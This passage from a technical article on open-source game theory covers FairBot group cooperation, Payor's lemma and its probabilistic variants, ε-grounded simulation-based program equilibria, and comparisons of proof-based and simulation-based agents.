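The same proof works for any number of FairBots. It should also work with limited proof searches, because the bounded Löb's theorem of Duclaux and colleagues applies to the sentence "all three cooperate". *Modal fixpoint cooperation without Loeb's theorem* derives group cooperation from a different condition.

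The rule protects each FairBot from exploitation, but a single defector can stop the whole group from cooperating. In one three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 2 points and gives each of the others 3. Three FairBots get 4 points each. If DefectBot replaces one of them, everyone gets 0.

A more lenient agent might cooperate if PA proves that *at least one* of the others does. Two lenient agents would cooperate even alongside DefectBot, and each would get 1. But DefectBot would get 6, more than the 4 it would get by cooperating, so three lenient agents don't form an equilibrium. Three strict FairBots form a strong equilibrium. If two players switch programs together and either defects, the remaining FairBot defects too, and the two can get at most 1 each by cooperating with each other.

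### Knowing whom to punish

In some games, the players have to punish a particular offender, so refusing to cooperate isn't enough. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can do nothing or transfer 3 points from one of them to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6.

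If player 2 defects, it gets 11. If player 1 defects in response, player 2 still gets 8, which is more than the 6 it would get by cooperating. Player 3 must also defect to bring this down to 5. But player 1 then sees two defectors and has to identify which one defected first. Programs that compare texts can do this because only the offender's text is different, but a program that simulates one randomly chosen opponent can't, since the defection it sees might itself be a punishment.

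Modal agents can use the order of the worlds. Suppose players 2 and 3 submit agents that cooperate only if PA proves that everyone else follows the cooperative plan. If player 2 submits a different agent that defects for the first time at world w, player 3 still cooperates at world w and defects only from world w+1 onwards. Let p₂ and p₃ mean that players 2 and 3 cooperate. Player 1 can fine player 2 under the condition

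> ¬□((p₃ ∧ □p₃) → p₂).

This condition is true when player 2 defected at some lower world while player 3 cooperated there and at every world below it. Swapping p₂ and p₃ gives the condition for fining player 3. An agent that is only punishing someone else never meets the condition for a fine, so only the original offender is fined. Player 2 then gets at most 5, and the cooperative plan is an equilibrium among modal agents.

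Kalai and colleagues limited their theorem to two players partly because further choices arise with three or more. For example, the punishment can be harsher if the punishers can coordinate in secret, and the answer may also depend on whether every player can see every commitment.

### Dividing a prize by majority

Barasz and colleagues found it harder to imagine three agents agreeing on how to divide a fixed prize, which they lose unless a majority accepts the same division. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* analyses a version with three pirates and ten gold coins. Each pirate proposes a division. If at least two proposals match, the pirates follow that division. Otherwise, the coins go overboard.

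Many divisions are Nash equilibria. If all three pirates propose that the first gets everything, no pirate can change the result alone, because the other two proposals still match. But no division is a strong equilibrium. Whatever the three expect to get, some pair expects at most 6⅔ coins between them. That pair can agree to take all ten and divide them so that both gain. The third pirate's program can't prevent this, however well it predicts the others, because two matching proposals are enough to decide the division.

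A Löbian circle can form between any two pirates, so the difficulty is determining which two. Suppose each pirate is willing to split the coins equally with either of the others, and proposes a split with a partner if PA proves that the partner proposes the same split. Pirate 1 tries pirate 2 first, pirate 2 tries pirate 3 first, and pirate 3 tries pirate 1 first. The table shows the partner in each pirate's proposal.

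| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Later worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate 1 | Pirate 2 | Pirate 3 | None | None |
| Pirate 2 | Pirate 3 | Pirate 1 | None | None |
| Pirate 3 | Pirate 1 | Pirate 2 | None | None |

No two proposals match, so the coins go overboard. If pirates 1 and 2 tried each other first, they would get five coins each and pirate 3 would get none. Pirate 3's author could then offer pirate 1 six coins and keep four. That would leave pirate 2 with nothing, so its author would have a reason to make a better offer.

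## Can programs cooperate this way without Löb's theorem or without proofs?

FairBot's cooperation depends on Löb's theorem, which turns a proof of "if φ is provable, then φ" into a proof of φ. James Payor, a researcher working on machine-checked proof, found this an unsatisfying model of how players choose. He wanted a rule closer to "cooperate if you can prove that your opponents would cooperate if you did". Other researchers have dropped proofs and let programs run one another instead.

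### Payor's lemma

The first approach rests on a relative of Löb's theorem.

**Payor's lemma.** If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

The proof, which Critch published in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), takes six lines. PA proves each of them:

1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), by necessitation and distribution from line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, the premise.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
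5. □(□x → x), by necessitation from line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this proof needs neither an extra self-referring sentence ψ nor the principle □A → □□A. Kumar (2023) notes in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* that the proof works even in K, a basic modal logic in which the box obeys only necessitation and distribution. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for this proof, against about 18 for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem.

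The lemma starts from a stronger premise than Löb's theorem does, so it does not replace the theorem. Line 4 of the proof is the premise of Löb's theorem, and the proof needs Payor's premise to reach it. Critch, Dennis and Russell had conjectured in 2022 that Löb's theorem itself can be proved without the extra sentence, by a proof that refers to itself. The lemma does not settle that conjecture.

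Critch uses the lemma to show that a group cooperates. Let A, B and C mean that the first, second and third agents cooperate, and let E mean that all three do. Each agent searches for proofs in its own theory, which contains PA. Write □₁, □₂ and □₃ for provability in these theories, and □\*φ for the claim that all three theories prove φ. The agents satisfy these conditions:

- □₁(□\*E → E) → A
- □₂(□\*E → E) → B
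- □₃(□\*E → E) → C

An agent therefore cooperates if it can prove that a proof of cooperation accepted by everyone would make everyone cooperate. If all three theories prove □\*E → E, all three agents cooperate, so □\*(□\*E → E) → E. This is the lemma's premise with E as x and □\* as the box, so all three do cooperate. Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) puts this in terms of trust. A group is trustworthy if it cooperates whenever it verifies that it will, and a group that cooperates whenever it verifies that it is trustworthy does in fact cooperate.

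If all the agents search for proofs in PA, their behaviour is not new. Löb's axiom makes □(□E → E) equivalent to □E, and agents with the rule □E make the same moves as three FairBots that each cooperate only if they find a proof that the other two cooperate. A comment on Critch's post shows that the two-player rule A ↔ □(□A → B) likewise reduces to FairBot's rule, A ↔ □B. The lemma does add a proof that might still work where Löb's theorem fails.

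Payor's *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) gives several related designs. In one, a program with CIMCIC's rule plays against FairBot. Let A mean that CIMCIC cooperates and B that FairBot does. Then A ↔ □(A → B) and B ↔ □A. CIMCIC cooperates only if it finds a proof of A → B, and PA can verify that proof, so A → □A. By FairBot's rule, □A implies B. PA therefore proves A → B, so CIMCIC finds the proof it needs and both programs cooperate.

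In another design, the members of a group hand the decision to a shared process X, which activates if it can prove that its provable activation would make everyone cooperate. The logic is simpler, but Payor warns that the process can be manipulated if nobody checks it reliably. While writing the post, Payor found that a process of this kind can be used to prove Löb's theorem, and concluded that "maybe these are more like Löb than I thought". Payor added in a later note that the constructions do seem better founded than the Löbian ones, but could not yet explain why.

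### Implications that are true for the wrong reason

Readers of Critch's post noticed a loophole. The implication □E → E is true whenever E has no proof, so an agent that proved "E has no proof" would also prove the implication and cooperate, even if the others were going to defect. This cannot happen with unlimited searches, because PA never proves that a sentence has no PA proof.

Limits on proof length remove that protection. In a comment, Critch sketched a bounded lemma for a sentence x equivalent to "there is a long proof that if x has a short proof, then x". If x means "everyone cooperates" and DefectBot is in the group, x is false. The agent can prove that x has no short proof if the limit on the long proof is high enough for it to check every short proof. It then cooperates, and DefectBot exploits it.

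Another comment reverses the two limits. The program cooperates if it finds a proof of i characters that "if some proof of i + C characters shows that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", where C is a fixed allowance. Finding this proof makes the program cooperate, and i + C characters is meant to be enough to prove that it does. The "if" condition is then true, so the opponent cooperates. Neither comment works out the proof lengths in detail.

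### From proof to probable belief

Löb's theorem fails if the box means "I think it very likely that" instead of "PA proves that". As Demski explains in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), someone can be confident that their belief about a claim is accurate without thinking the claim likely, for instance because they think it very unlikely. Payor's lemma makes weaker assumptions about the box, so it has a better chance of holding under this reading.

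In Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023), B(s) means that the probability of s is above a threshold c. Distribution fails for this operator. If c is 0.9, and a and a → b each have a probability just above 0.9, then b is only guaranteed a probability above 0.8. In general, the guarantee drops from c to 2c − 1, and each further use of distribution would lower it again.

Line 2 of Payor's proof, however, needs B(a) → B(b) only when a → b is a theorem, and in that case b is at least as probable as a. Necessitation also holds, because a theorem has probability 1. All six lines of the proof therefore hold with B in place of the box.

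The proof assumes that the system can prove these facts about its own probabilities. Demski did not show that this assumption is consistent with the other laws of probability. It might not be, because a system that can express statements about its own probabilities can also form sentences such as "this sentence has a probability below one half".

Kumar tried to supply a consistent system, using a logic that Christiano and others had proposed in 2012. Kumar's argument relied on probability 1 being equivalent to provability, and Demski objected that the two are not equivalent in that logic. The logic must assign probability 1 to the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 1", although the sentence is neither true nor provable. Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused", but stood by some of its intuitions.

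Even a sound version would have the loophole described above. In the 2012 logic, a system that gives E a probability below the threshold is certain that it does so. If DefectBot is in the group, E has probability 0, so Kumar's agents are certain that they don't believe E. They are therefore certain of "if we believe E, then E", so their rule makes them cooperate, and DefectBot exploits them. The original agents avoid this because PA can't prove that a statement is unprovable in PA.

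Demski still considers Payor's lemma a more promising starting point than Löb's theorem. Whether two Löbian programs cooperate can depend on whether one of them uses PA or PA+1, although a reasoner who trusts both theories should hardly care which one it uses. But Demski had not found a general decision procedure for the probabilistic case by November 2025, and LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, describes the probabilistic version only as a possibility.

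### Running the opponent

A program can also predict its opponent by running it, if something stops the two from simulating each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, does this with a small amount of randomness. The program, called ε-grounded FairBot, has two instructions:

> With probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and make the same move.

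When two of these programs meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. At each level, the program has a chance ε of cooperating without running another simulation. The chance of getting through n levels without stopping is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0, so the process halts with probability 1. On average it runs 1/ε programs. The last one cooperates and every program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate with probability 1.

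However, the program can be exploited. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so on average DefectBot gains 3ε and the program loses ε. A smaller ε reduces the loss but lengthens the chain of simulations.

| ε | Average number of programs run for one move | DefectBot's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 |

Cooperation is an equilibrium as long as ε is at most 2/3. Suppose a player submits a different program, which cooperates with the simulator with probability q. The program receives the same input in a simulation as in the real game, so q is the same in both. The simulator therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q.

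With the payoffs used here, a player gains 3 if the opponent cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating. The other program's average payoff is

> 3(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

If ε is below 2/3, the program's expected payoff rises with q and reaches its maximum of 2 when the program always cooperates. At exactly 2/3, every program gets 2. Above 2/3, DefectBot does better than a cooperator. The two players don't need the same ε, and one of them can even use 0, because the other will end the chain of simulations.

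### Which outcomes simulation can reach

Two of these programs behave like tit-for-tat in an imaginary repeated game, where each simulation stands for an earlier round. Oesterheld's general version replaces "make the same move" with any rule for responding to the opponent's simulated move, but that rule can use only one earlier move.

Simulation is harder to use with more than two players. If each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so the expected number grows without limit when ε is below 1/2. Simulating just one opponent, chosen at random, avoids this growth, but the program may then lack the information to identify which player to punish.

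Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by letting all the programs read one shared sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε, and this count is the number of earlier rounds. If ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.07, there are two earlier rounds. To reconstruct the first, a program runs everyone's program, including its own, on the sequence starting at 0.07. To reconstruct the second, it runs them on the sequence starting at 0.35. It then chooses a move based on both rounds. A simulated program always has fewer earlier rounds than the program running it, so the process ends. A simulated program also cannot detect that it is being simulated.

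The programs repeat the same simulations many times, and for small ε their average running time is infinite even though they halt with probability 1. If they store and reuse each result, the average becomes finite, and it grows only polynomially in 1/ε if their rules for choosing moves are quick to compute.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, with shared randomness, these programs can sustain any combination of average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their moves, as long as each player gets more than their minimax value. This includes payoffs from lotteries, such as a coin toss to decide which of two firms enters a market.

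Without shared randomness, programs cannot reach some of Tennenholtz's equilibria. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example of three pirates who hold 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, based on a random number that stays the same throughout each set of simulations. Another pirate who simulates it sees a defection only 3/4 of the time, and otherwise has to cooperate. The other two pirates draw their random numbers independently, so they both see a defection only 9/16 of the time. The first pirate averages 10.75 if they respond by hiring a lawyer, and about 10.66 if they respond by defecting. Both are more than 10, so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium of these programs. With shared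 random numbers, the two would have detected the defection together.

The problem disappears in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here is such a game, since a player gains 3 if the opponent cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating. In these games, independent randomness is enough to achieve any payoffs that the players can reach without coordinating, if each gets more than their minimax value. For games in general, Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, even simulators that are more elaborate can't match Tennenholtz's theorem. Exactly which payoffs they can reach is an open question.

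### Do provers and simulators cooperate with each other?

Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that different kinds of these programs mostly cooperate with one another. FairBot, CIMCIC, ε-grounded FairBot and a slightly modified PrudentBot all do, and if ε is at most 2/3, every pair of them is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

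A simulator either cooperates outright or makes the same move as its opponent, so playing against one is like playing against a copy of oneself. For FairBot, let s be the sentence "the simulator cooperates with FairBot".

1. If PA proves s, FairBot cooperates, by FairBot's rule.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the simulator, whether or not it runs the simulation.
3. PA can follow both steps, so PA ⊢ □s → s.
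4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves s, and both cooperate.

CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here. It looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent does too, and step 2 is such a proof.

PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but the simulator sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot therefore requires only a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The simulator does so with probability 1 − ε, so it passes if θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1, for example, θ can be 0.9 but not 0.95. If the simulator fails the check, PrudentBot defects, and the simulator cooperates only with probability ε.

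These proofs work in PA even though it has no axioms about chance. Oesterheld treats a random program as an ordinary program that also receives a string of random bits. A proof in PA can then handle the strings that make the simulator cooperate outright separately from those that make it run its opponent.

These results are for a FairBot with an unlimited proof search. A real simulator would have to run FairBot(k), including its whole proof search, so it would be as slow as its opponent.

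### Proofs or simulation?

The table compares a length-limited FairBot with the two-player simulator.

| | FairBot(k) | ε-grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | Exponential in k for an exhaustive search | About 1/ε runs against its own kind |
| Access to the opponent | Its source code, in a form that allows short proofs | A copy to run on chosen inputs |
| Shared randomness | Not needed | Not needed here, but needed for some outcomes of other games |
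| Opponent rewritten without changing its behaviour | Still cooperates if a short enough proof exists | Still cooperates |
| Opponent that cooperates 99% of the time | Defects | Cooperates slightly more than 99% of the time |
| DefectBot | Always defects | Cooperates with probability ε |

Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation mainly because of the second row. If the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be impossible, but running it is easy. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also uses simulation, because proving how an arbitrary program behaves is beyond its author's skills, though it notes that simulations can take a long time.

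Running a copy of the opponent can also mislead, because a program that could tell a simulation from the real game could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the game. The equilibrium result excludes this by giving the program identical inputs in both. Programs that use shared randomness also have to control the random numbers their simulated opponents receive.

In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch argues the opposite, that written arguments are much more efficient than simulations. An argument about an opponent's reasoning can refer to itself and stop, whereas simulations nest inside one another until the computer runs out of memory. This is a good argument for using proofs that have already been found, but it is less persuasive for FairBot(k), which has to search for its proof. It is also weaker against randomised simulators, which rarely nest very deeply.

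Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and proof "two sides of the same coin", because a completed simulation is a proof of what the simulated program does. But when each program's move depends on the other's, a plain simulation never finishes, though a proof can still exist.

Programs with very little computing power may use neither Löb's theorem nor proofs. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), host Daniel Filan recalled a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which many entrants searched the opponent's code for a string that meant "I will cooperate with you". Filan doubted that this quite made sense but thought such tricks could be better than nothing.

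### Acting before a proof is found

FairBot(k) defects against an opponent whose cooperation it has almost proved, just as it defects against DefectBot. Levine suggests that a program facing unfamiliar code may need degrees of confidence instead of proofs, and points to logical induction as a way to assign them.

A logical inductor gives each arithmetical sentence a price between 0 and 1, as if it were a share in a stock market, and revises the prices every day while a slow process of deduction reveals which sentences are theorems. By definition, no trader who computes in polynomial time and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from these prices. A program can use the price of the sentence "the opponent cooperates" as a measure of confidence before anyone has a proof.

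Levine doesn't propose a rule for acting on the price, and the obvious one has the same difficulty that Löb's theorem resolves for FairBot. Suppose two programs share a logical inductor, and each cooperates today if today's price for "both cooperate today" is above 0.9. Both cooperate if the price is near 1 and defect if it is near 0, so the price is accurate either way. No trader can profit from it, so the definition of a logical inductor doesn't determine which will happen.

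Payor's condition would rule out the low price. Each program would instead cooperate when it was confident of "if the price is above 0.9, we both cooperate". A low price would make that implication true, so the programs would cooperate. But they would also cooperate with DefectBot.
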